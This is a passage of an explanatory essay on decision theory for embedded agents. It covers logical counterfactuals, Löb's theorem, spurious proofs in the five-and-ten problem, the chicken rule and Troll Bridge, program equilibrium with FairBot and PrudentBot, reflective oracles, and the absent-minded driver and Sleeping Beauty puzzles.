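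Dai replied that he had been explicit about this in his 2009 post, where he even suggested allowing for the possibility that all mathematical structures exist. Another commenter said that no unusual metaphysics was necessary, because an artificial agent could have ordinary beliefs about what exists and still judge an act by whether it belongs to the most successful strategy. Schmied asked in what sense refusing is successful for an agent that has already received the threat and will now be worse off if it refuses.

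His question applies more to updatelessness than to the algorithmic view, and he says he mostly uses "FDT" to mean updatelessness. The blackmailed agent has to give weight to situations that its observations rule out, but an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma does not, because both twins exist in the same world and neither has seen what the other did. To cooperate on algorithmic grounds, a twin has to accept that two bodies can run the same procedure and that its choice is the output of that procedure.

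## How can a procedure reason about outputs it will not give?

To decide on algorithmic grounds, a twin has to compare what follows if its procedure returns "cooperate" with what follows if it returns "defect". But a deterministic procedure returns only one of these on a given input, and which one it returns is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. One of the two suppositions therefore contradicts a mathematical fact. A claim about what would follow from such a supposition is a *logical counterfactual*.

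Most models of agents avoid the problem by leaving the act open. In the standard model that *Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out, for example, the agent's world-model includes a rule for how the world changes at each step:

State × Act → ΔState

The agent can put any act into this rule, because nothing in the rule determines what she will do. But if her world-model contains her own source code, it already implies what she will do, even if she hasn't worked it out yet.

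People seem able to reason about actions they know they won't take. *Embedded Agency* describes someone who can take either $5 or $10 and knows that she will take the $10. When she imagines taking the $5, she may think "I'd have to be blind", but she still concludes that she would end up with less money. A formal procedure that does as well has proved surprisingly hard to write down.

### How a program can refer to itself

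Consider this instruction:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself. Programmers use the same trick, called *quining*, to write programs that print their own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem generalises it. Suppose f is a program that takes some source code and another input x. Then there is a program p that does to its own source code whatever f would do to it:

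p(x) = f(source code of p, x)

A programmer can therefore write a program that uses its own source code as data. The program might count the characters in its code or check whether another program has the same code, and neither leads to a contradiction. Even a program written to work out its own output and return the opposite creates no contradiction. If it tries to do this by running its own code, it keeps starting over and never returns anything.

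Difficulties arise when a program acts on what it can prove about itself.

### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can prove facts about what programs do and about which statements have proofs in PA. Logicians write □P for "P has a proof in PA".

Anyone who trusts PA will accept that □P implies P, whatever P is. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA itself can prove this only for some statements:

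If PA proves "□P implies P", then PA proves P.

Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. We may be sure that if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But PA can prove "if PA proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true" only if it can also prove the conjecture itself.

According to an article in Inference, Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence H that means "H is provable" is itself provable. By definition, □H implies H, so H is provable by Löb's theorem.

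The proof uses a trick like quining. Suppose PA proves "□P implies P", and let L be a sentence equivalent to "□L implies P".

1. Suppose L has a proof. PA can then prove □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. From L and □L, PA proves P, so □P is true.
2. Since □P implies P, P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that □L implies P. PA can prove both steps, so it proves "□L implies P", which is equivalent to L.
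4. L therefore has a proof, so PA also proves □L. Together, L and □L give P.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* writes the agent and its universe as two programs, A and U, which can refer to each other's source code. U returns whatever amount A picks. A works like this:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5, U returns x, and if A returns 10, U returns y".
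2. If one of these proofs has x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

We would expect A to return 10, but it returns 5 if it searches long enough. Let P be the statement "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. A finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The second half is also true, because A doesn't return 10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false.
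5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

These steps depend only on the source code of the two programs, so PA can prove that □P implies P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. A finds the proof and takes the $5. (Strictly, A only searches proofs up to some length, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

A has made no logical mistake, since P is true. However, A uses "if A returns 10, U returns 0" as information about what the $10 note is worth, but that statement is true only because A leaves the note behind. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of proof a *spurious proof*. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because A would only confirm that P is true.

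A takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise, but a spurious proof may also mislead an agent with a less contrived rule. Suppose an agent looks for any proof about what both acts lead to and takes the better act. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because a very short proof shows that each note is worth its face value. But if we replace U with a more complicated program that does the same thing, that proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

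Someone could also mislead an agent deliberately. Suppose another program searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of P, then shows that proof to an agent that acts on any valid proof. If P has a proof, the program finds it, the agent takes the $5, and P is true. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof.

Making the agent uncertain about its hardware, so that it can never be sure what it will do, often fails to solve the problem, though many people suggest it. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the same trouble when it reasons about that case. Uncertainty can also lead the agent to imagine the wrong alternatives. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would have to be malfunctioning to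 do it. If that is why it goes left, it may never find out that the right path is better.

### Doing what you have proved you won't do

Under the *chicken rule*, if an agent proves that it won't do an act, it immediately does that act. If PA is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, because it would then do the act and make the proof's conclusion false.

The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. PA proves that taking the $10 yields $10. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields nothing, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, which the rule prevents.

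Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that gets the same protection from the order of its search. It has the type

Environment's source code × Agent's source code → Policy

The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks every policy and returns the first one that PA proves would lead to that outcome. Since a false statement implies anything, PA would also prove that a policy it had ruled out leads to the best outcome, and the algorithm would return that policy. So if the algorithm is evaluating its own options and PA is consistent, PA can't rule out any of them.

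This approach can find the agent's copies without help. Consider the researcher who predicts the agent using a copy of its original code, then threatens to release a virus. The best outcome is that he never releases it. The algorithm finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, but it finds one for refusing, because the researcher's copy would refuse too. So it returns "refuse". Recognising the copy is part of the proof, so nobody has to draw an arrow from the agent to the copy.

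No program can always tell whether a proof exists, so the algorithm defines the best policy but isn't something we could run. The algorithm also needs a proof that a policy leads to a particular outcome, so it can't weigh risks.

The algorithm can also fail when it evaluates another program. Suppose a program always returns "low", and the payoff is 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". PA proves that the program doesn't return "medium", so it also proves "if it returns 'medium', the payoff is 3". The algorithm may therefore recommend "medium". Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to talk about what would happen if this program chose "high", since it is no more of an agent than a rock with "low" written on it.

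The algorithm can also lose to a less capable opponent. In a game by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human writes 9 because he has heard that his opponent is an excellent predictor. The algorithm proves that he writes 9, so the best it can do is write 1.

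### Random acts and supplied graphs

Another repair is to have the agent do each act at random once in a while, which computer scientists call *exploration*. An agent that occasionally takes the $10 will see that it is worth $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat exploring as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

This unpredictability can cause problems when others try to predict the agent. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might fail to foresee a single random theft, or might decide not to punish it, so an applicant who stole only at random could learn that stealing pays. But if she stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire her. By exploring, an agent learns what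 happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when that action is part of its normal behaviour.

The third repair gives the agent a graph of logical dependence, as functional decision theory does. The agent sets the node for its own output to "take the $10" and follows the arrows to find that it gets $10. It never has to derive what follows logically from a false statement, so a spurious proof can't mislead it.

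But someone has to supply the graph's arrows, and no general rule exists yet for drawing them. If a program returned a different output from its real one, at least one law of logic or fact of arithmetic would have to fail, and the graph has to specify which other facts would change along with the output.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem in which the chicken rule itself causes trouble. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent could instead take a worse route through the stream. The payoffs in the first version are:

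| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Don't cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent looks for proofs about what each act yields and does the act with the highest provable payoff. Let Q be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". We can reason in PA as follows:

1. Suppose that Q has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. Not crossing provably yields 0. So the agent must also have found a proof that crossing yields 0 or 10, or it wouldn't have crossed.
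3. PA can verify that the agent crosses, so it proves that the agent gets −10 and also that it gets something else. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if Q has a proof, Q is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q, so the agent stays where it is. If PA is consistent, as almost everybody believes, the bridge would have been safe.

A reader of the post thought this reasoning was sane, because PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so an agent that acts only on proofs shouldn't cross. Demski agrees that such an agent can't be expected to cross, but he objects to its certainty that the bridge would have exploded, since it ought to be unsure. He compares the agent to a chess player who considers a move and thinks "I'd have to be insane to play that, so the rest of my moves would be terrible". She can't tell whether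 the move is insane until she has worked out its consequences without assuming that it is.

The next version is harder to defend because the agent can weigh risks. It assigns probabilities, giving zero to anything PA refutes. A chicken rule makes it take any act to which it assigns probability zero. Otherwise, it takes the act with the highest expected utility and stays put if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

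If the agent assigned probability r to the explosion, crossing would be worth 10 − 20r, so it should cross whenever r is below one half. But it can reason much as before. Suppose that crossing provably yields −10 and that the agent crosses. It can't have crossed to maximize expected utility, because staying put is worth 0. The chicken rule must have made it cross, so the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem, crossing provably yields −10.

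The agent is therefore certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it stays put. It would do the same if an explosion had a utility of -0.000001, even though crossing safely has a utility of 10. It no longer thinks there is any chance of crossing safely, so caution doesn't explain its choice.

Exploration doesn't avoid this problem either. Demski arranges four rules in a series, each similar to the next:

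| Rule | The agent does an act if |
|---|---|
| Chicken rule for proofs | it proves that it won't do the act |
| Chicken rule for probabilities | it gives the act probability zero |
| Chicken rule with a threshold | it gives the act a probability below some small number |
| Random exploration | a random device selects the act |

A similar proof works for an exploring agent if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. One such agent uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves as it finds more proofs. The agent may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again.

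An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning can do better. If it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses and keeps crossing. An agent that starts out pessimistic may never learn to cross, because it would cross only at random and the troll would punish it every time. Demski doesn't count this failure as an example of the problem, since the agent is responding sensibly to its experience.

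An agent given a graph from outside could also cross. If the graph has no arrow from the agent's output to the consistency of PA, setting the output to "cross" leaves the agent as confident in PA as before. But whoever draws the graph has already decided that the agent can't affect the consistency of PA, which a theory of logical counterfactuals was supposed to explain.

Eisenstat's problem was originally a reply to a different idea, judging logical counterfactuals by the lengths of proofs. Roughly, we might trust a short proof that an act leads to some outcome if it would take a much longer proof to show that the agent won't do the act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where one act yields 5, and the other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. As in Troll Bridge, the short proof connects the second act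 to the inconsistency of PA, which intuitively isn't a consequence of the act.

Demski calls this a catch-22 because agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, which are much more common than troll bridges, but the rule creates a new way for them to go wrong. He allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, in which case we would have to accept that agents can fail this way.

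### Programs that read each other's source code

In the five-and-ten problem, Löb's theorem leads an agent to take $5 when it could have taken $10. The same theorem can help programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose each player submits a program instead of choosing an act, and each program receives the other's source code before it cooperates or defects. The programs have the type

Program → Act

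"Program" has to mean source code rather than a function. If a strategy could be any function from strategies to acts, then with two possible acts there would always be more such functions than strategies, by the same kind of argument that showed Garrabrant's procedures to be lossy. Source code avoids this contradiction because many functions have no program that computes them.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe the whole game with a function that runs one program on another's code:

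run: Program × Program → Act

Every program in the game must finish running, whatever opponent it faces. This rules out the obvious strategy of simulating the opponent and copying its action, because two programs using it would each simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed *program equilibrium* in 2004. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program against the other's. One program, *CliqueBot*, cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots each win $1,000,000. A player who submitted any other program against CliqueBot would face a defector and win at most $1,000, so the pair is in equilibrium.

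CliqueBot defects if its opponent's code differs from its own by even an extra space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, *FairBot*, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and defects otherwise. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it.

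When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code. Let C₁ be "the first FairBot cooperates" and C₂ be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. If C₁ has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □C₁ implies C₂.
2. In the same way, □C₂ implies C₁.
3. If "C₁ and C₂" has a proof, then each part has a proof, so both programs cooperate. So □(C₁ and C₂) implies C₁ and C₂.
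4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C₁ and C₂. Both programs find the proofs and cooperate.

Slepnev was the first to prove this result. It holds even if the two programs have different code or are written in different programming languages. They can also use different axiom systems, as long as both can prove everything that a suitable common system proves.

The outcome depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. Suppose two programs each defect if they prove that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the proof above shows that both defect. So they get $1,000 each instead of $1,000,000, even though, unlike FairBot, they cooperate by default.

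FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would win $1,000 more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

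For the second proof only, PrudentBot uses a stronger system than PA, which adds an axiom that PA is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects. The proof requires showing that FairBot won't find a false proof that this program cooperates, and PA can't show that because it can't prove its own consistency.

A real program can't search every possible proof. Andrew Critch solved this problem in 2016 by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. He used it to show that two programs will cooperate with each other if each searches all proofs up to a large enough length and defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked results of this kind with Lean, a computer system that verifies each step of a proof.

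Duclaux and colleagues also let programs have incomplete information about each other. Instead of source code, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing:

ΔProgram → Act

Another function, of type Program → ΔProgram, determines what each program learns about its opponent. If this function always returns the same distribution, the programs learn nothing, and the game is equivalent to the ordinary one. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that the programs could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium when they had more information about each other.

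None of these programs uses a logical counterfactual. FairBot tries to prove what its opponent does, but it does not evaluate what would happen if its own output were different. The person who submits FairBot makes that comparison when she considers which other programs she could submit. She can do this without contradiction because no code in the game determines her choice. Program equilibrium therefore shows how to choose a program from outside, but an agent that is itself a program still needs a way to compare its own possible outputs.

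### Conditioning on an output you haven't worked out

Someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of π might reasonably give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 1/10, although only one is logically possible. An agent can have the same *logical uncertainty* about its own output, even if it knows its source code and all the laws of logic. It could then use conditional probabilities in place of logical counterfactuals, and estimate its expected payoff given that it returns 5 and given that it returns 10.

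This is evidential decision theory applied to mathematical facts, with familiar weaknesses. If the agent works out its own output too early, it gives its other options probability zero and can't condition on them. The chicken rule prevents this but leaves the agent vulnerable to the Troll Bridge problem. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because in both cases the agent avoids an act that would be a sign of something wrong inside it.

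In a discussion of Jessica Taylor's post *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that the agent could treat conditional probabilities as basic, like the Rényi–Popper measures that Joyce recommends for acts of probability zero. The agent could then accept a proof of "if I cross, the bridge explodes" without having to give the explosion a high probability conditional on crossing. He claims this would handle both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. The drawback, as with those measures, is that the agent needs these probabilities as a separate input.

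Logical uncertainty also helps an agent reason about what its successors or future selves will do. Suppose an agent acts only on proofs and wants to hand its work to a successor that uses the same axioms. The agent needs to know that any act the successor proves safe really is safe. This has the form "□P implies P", and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it only for acts that it can already prove safe itself.

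In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that agents that reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle. They sketch results about when agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless ones, would keep their decision procedure.

### Taylor's two alternatives

Taylor argues that there can never be a good account of logical counterfactuals, because we can't reason very far about an incoherent world before reaching a contradiction. Her example is a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes act X. Later, it runs A and confirms that A outputs X in that situation. But when it acted, it felt that it could have taken act Y, and the problem is to explain in what sense it could have.

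Her first answer is *counterfactual nonrealism*, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can use ordinary "if" statements about each act. Once it knows that it took X, every statement that begins "if I took Y" is trivially true and therefore useless.

This avoids incoherent worlds, but it makes what counts as possible depend on who is considering it. A faster computer might already have computed what the robot will do while the robot is still choosing. The two would then disagree about which "if" statements are informative, which makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another has chosen well. Spurious proofs also remain a problem.

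Taylor came to prefer *policy-dependent source code*. If the robot had taken Y on seeing that its code was A, its policy would have been different. The same code can't produce two different policies, so its code would have been something other than A, perhaps B. It would then have seen B instead. The robot's world-model therefore has to include a function of type

Policy → Source code

The robot can now imagine taking Y without contradicting any fact of mathematics. A proof that A outputs X is also harmless, because it implies only that a robot that takes Y doesn't run A. Taylor concludes that this approach doesn't need the chicken rule. The drawback is that what the robot sees at one moment can depend on what it would do later. If its code had been B, something would also have been different when the programmers wrote it.

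Demski objects that a world where a robot has different code may differ from ours in many irrelevant ways. Suppose the robot repeatedly chooses between a left path worth $10 and a right path worth $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world where its code goes right even after long experience of the left path being better. Perhaps such code is common only in worlds where the right path sometimes pays very well.

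Demski imagines exceptional robots, numbered by N, that go right if they have played at least N rounds and gone right at most one time in N. If 10% of these robots live in worlds with enormous payoffs, we should expect to find one of these lucky robots by about N = 10. Whenever the real robot's share of right turns falls to one in ten, it thinks it could turn out to be the lucky robot if it goes right again. It therefore keeps going right about 10% of the time, which costs it an average of $0.50 a round. Demski admits he is guessing how such a robot would reason.

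Taylor replies that using logical counterfactuals is stranger, because it requires imagining that a perfect maximiser goes right even though left has the higher payoff. She finds it easier to imagine that the robot has other goals or isn't a perfect maximiser. She accepts that her proposal resembles evidential decision theory, because both treat what kind of agent you are as depending on your choice.

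Taylor's proposal replaces an impossible supposition with a possible one, but the type signature still leaves open which code would go with each policy. The smallest change would be to add an exception to A for this one situation, but Taylor thinks a troll could punish an agent for imagining itself with such odd code.

### Reflective oracles

Two agents that try to predict each other face a related difficulty. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in every case. No oracle can report what every program returns if the programs can consult it, because a program could ask what it will return and then return the opposite.

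In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed *reflective oracles*, which avoid this contradiction by sometimes answering at random. A question consists of a program, which may itself use chance and consult the oracle, and a number p. For programs that always finish and return 0 or 1, the oracle answers "yes" if the program returns 1 with a probability greater than p and "no" if the probability is less than p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way at random. Its type is

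Program × Number → ΔAnswer

Now suppose the contrary program queries the oracle about whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". The oracle can't always answer "yes", because the program would then never return 1, and it can't always answer "no", because the program would then always return 1. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

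Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a single oracle can meet these conditions for every such program. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as does Nash's proof that finite games have equilibria. In matching pennies, two agents that consult the oracle to find their best act will each show heads half the time, which is the game's equilibrium. No ordinary program can replace the oracle exactly, so this is also a theory of ideal agents.

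To evaluate an act, an agent can ask the oracle about a program that describes its world, with the act filled in where the agent's choice goes. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, if the agent fills in only its own act, its twin's act stays the same and defecting pays $1,000 more. If it fills in the same act for its twin too, it cooperates. The oracle can answer questions about either program, but it doesn't determine which one the agent should ask about.

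## What happens when the same procedure runs more than once?

A deterministic procedure of type Observation → Act returns the same act every time it receives the same observation. Wei Dai's numbered copies could give different answers only because one saw the number 1 and the other saw 2. If both had seen the same number, they would have given the same answer under every policy and earned nothing.

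Randomising helps. The procedure can return a probability distribution over acts:

Observation → ΔAct

The procedure returns the same distribution each time, but separate draws from that distribution can produce different acts. If both copies see the same number and each tosses a fair coin, their answers differ half the time, so each has an expected payoff of $5. A single toss before the copying wouldn't help, because both copies would remember the same result.

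### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver planning her trip home from a bar. She should leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If she passes both, she spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two junctions look alike, and when she reaches one, she can't remember whether she has already passed another.

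A deterministic plan does the same thing at both junctions. Always exiting yields 0 and always driving on yields 1, so no such plan gets her home. Suppose instead that she drives on with probability p at each junction. She gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so

EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. Her best plan is therefore to drive on with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

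The driver has to randomise separately at each intersection. If she tossed a single coin in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always drive on", her expected payoff would be an average of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with proving in 1957 that randomising at each decision can beat every deterministic plan only when an agent may face the same situation twice without knowing it. If an agent faces each situation at most once, her expected payoff is a straight-line function of each probability she chooses, so 0 or 1 is always at least as good as anything in between. The driver's expected payoff is a curve because she uses the same probability p at both intersections.

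### Reconsidering at a junction

Suppose the driver can't randomise, so she plans to drive on. When she reaches a junction, she thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while her plan is worth 1, so she wants to exit, even though she always knew she would reach a junction and her preferences haven't changed. But if she is a driver who exits, she must be at the first junction, where exiting is worth 0.

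Her probability of being at the first junction is a *self-locating credence*, a probability about which person, copy or moment one is. If she continues past the first junction with probability p = 2/3, then over 300 trips she reaches the first junction 300 times and the second 200 times. Three-fifths of the junctions she reaches are first junctions, so her credence is 3/5.

How she should act on this credence depends on which choices she thinks she controls. Suppose she controls only her present choice and would drive on with probability 2/3 at the other junction.

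- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- Drive on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Both options are worth the same, so she has no reason to abandon her plan.

Now suppose she thinks that a new value of p would apply at this junction and at any later one. If she is at the first, p is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. If she is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Her expected payoff is

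3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This reaches its maximum of 9/5 at p = 1/3, compared with 8/5 for keeping to the plan. But a driver who used p = 1/3 at every junction would average only 1, the same as if she never exited.

Her credence would also be out of date, because a driver with p = 1/3 is at the first junction 3/4 of the time. If she keeps revising her credence and her plan until they agree, she ends up at p = 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when calculated in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein call this strategy, exiting with probability 5/9, the only time-consistent one.

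### Counting the second choice twice

We can find the mistake by looking at the effect of slightly raising p. At the first junction, driving on is worth 4 − 3p and exiting is worth 0, so raising p there gains 4 − 3p. At the second, driving on is worth 3 less than exiting, but she gets there only with probability p, so raising p there gains −3p. In the bar, she adds the two:

(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p

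A driver who thinks she controls only the present choice gets the same sum. She weights the two junctions in the ratio 1 to p, because she always reaches the first and reaches the second with probability p.

A driver who thinks she controls both choices counts (4 − 3p) − 3p for being at the first junction, because she includes the choice she will make later. She then adds another −3p for being at the second junction. Her total is 4 − 9p, which is zero at p = 4/9. She has counted the second choice twice, and because exiting is the better option there, she exits too often.

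Dai discussed the problem in 2009 in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, where a commenter found a related error. If we let the credence change along with p, the average payoff at a junction is

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

The numerator is exactly twice the planning formula, because the payoff from a trip that reaches both junctions is counted twice but received only once. The fraction is highest at about p = 0.53. The commenter said that the driver should use this average if someone offers her a bet at every junction on her payoff, but that she shouldn't try to maximise it.

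Double counting also explains a puzzle that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern raised. With p = 2/3, the driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 when she reaches a junction. So at a junction she would refuse an offer of 4/3 to call off the trip, though she would have thought it fair in the bar.

### Which choices does she control?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations in the bar and at the junction differ but don't conflict. They argue that a driver at one junction can determine only what she does there, though she knows she will reason the same way at the other. They call a choice *action-optimal* if, on these assumptions, she has no reason to depart from it. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that the best advance plan always passes a similar test.

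Dai's post lists drawbacks of the test. A plan can pass without being the best. If the driver can't randomise, no plan passes, because a driver who planned to exit would rather drive on, and vice versa, even though driving on is clearly the better plan. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board found that even the best plan can fail the test in variants where the driver's information doesn't sort her junctions into separate groups.

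In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a response to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single exception when she will soon be in identical circumstances. They also discuss Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two independent agents, each equally likely to come first. In that game, one agent could always exit while the other always drove on, for an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. A single driver can't do this, because her procedure receives the same input at both junctions.

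Piccione and Rubinstein then restate the paradox as a program that takes the three payoffs and returns a lottery between exiting and driving on:

Number × Number × Number → ΔAct

The driver runs the program at each junction. Before acting, she may accept its answer or replace the program, for the rest of the trip, with one that drives on with a different fixed probability. If the program returns 2/3 as the probability of driving on, and she assumes she accepted that answer at any earlier junction, a replacement that drives on with probability 1/3 looks better. 4/9 is the only answer for which no replacement looks better.

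Her mistake seems to be assuming that she accepted the answer at the first junction while rejecting it at the second. She had the same input at both, so if her reasoning would lead her to replace the program at the second junction, it would have led her to replace it at the first.

Dai avoids the issue by writing the whole trip as a program that calls the driver's source code S with two independent random strings, i and j. The payoff is 0 if S(i) is "exit", 4 if only S(j) is "exit", and 1 otherwise. S is again a deterministic function, with the random string as its input. It maximises the average payoff by exiting on one third of the strings. This calculation doesn't use the probability of being at the first junction. One commenter found that unsatisfying because the driver can surely have an opinion about where she is.

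Piccione and Rubinstein point out that "I am at the second junction" would be a poor choice of state in Savage's framework, because whether the driver reaches the second junction depends on what she chooses at the first.

### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga popularized the Sleeping Beauty problem, the best-known puzzle about self-locating credence, in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, erasing her memory of Monday in between. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

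*Halfers* say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake. *Thirders* say 1/3, because if we repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads. The driver's credence of 3/5 comes from the thirders' way of counting.

*The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, argues that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without any new information. A passenger rides in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each of two junctions. When he sets off, the probability that the car will take the first exit is 1/2. Two trips produce three arrivals at a junction on average, and at one of these the car takes the first exit. So when the passenger finds himself at a junction, that probability is 1/3.

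Piccione and Rubinstein show how a halfer can lose money in a problem with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. Each time Beauty wakes, a bookmaker offers a bet that wins her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. A halfer values it at ½ × $1.10 − ½ × $1 = $0.05 and accepts. But if the coin landed tails, she wakes twice and accepts both times, so her average loss across heads and tails is $0.45.

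This halfer reasons causally and counts only the bet in front of her. An evidential halfer would treat accepting now as evidence that she also accepts on the other waking, so she would value accepting at ½ × $1.10 − ½ × $2 = −$0.45 and refuse.

In 2010, the philosopher R. A. Briggs argued on grounds like these that thirders should follow CDT and halfers should follow EDT. Suppose Beauty wins *a* dollars after heads and loses *b* dollars on each waking after tails. A policy of accepting the bet earns *a*/2 − *b* dollars on average, so she should accept if *a* is more than 2*b*.

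| | Value of accepting | Accepts if |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder with CDT | a/3 − 2b/3 | a > 2b |
| Halfer with CDT | a/2 − b/2 | a > b |
| Thirder with EDT | a/3 − 4b/3 | a > 4b |
| Halfer with EDT | a/2 − b | a > 2b |

The halfer with CDT accepts some bets that lose money. The thirder with EDT refuses some that make money, such as a bet on heads at each waking that wins $3 or loses $1, which would earn an average of $0.50 per experiment. She makes the same mistake as the driver who ended up at p = 4/9. Her credence already gives tails double weight because tails leads to two wakings, and her decision theory then doubles the loss as well.

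A halfer's way of counting also works for the driver. Grove and Halpern considered giving each complete trip its original probability and dividing that probability equally among the junctions on that trip. If she then averages the payoffs of whole trips, she again gets 4p − 3p².

Betting results therefore can't settle whether halfers or thirders are right, since two of the four combinations bet well. A halfer who takes the algorithmic view, and counts all her wakings as runs of one procedure, places the same bets as a thirder who takes the physical view. Fair odds also depend on the terms of the bet, and would be even if the bookmaker settled only one bet per experiment however often Beauty woke.

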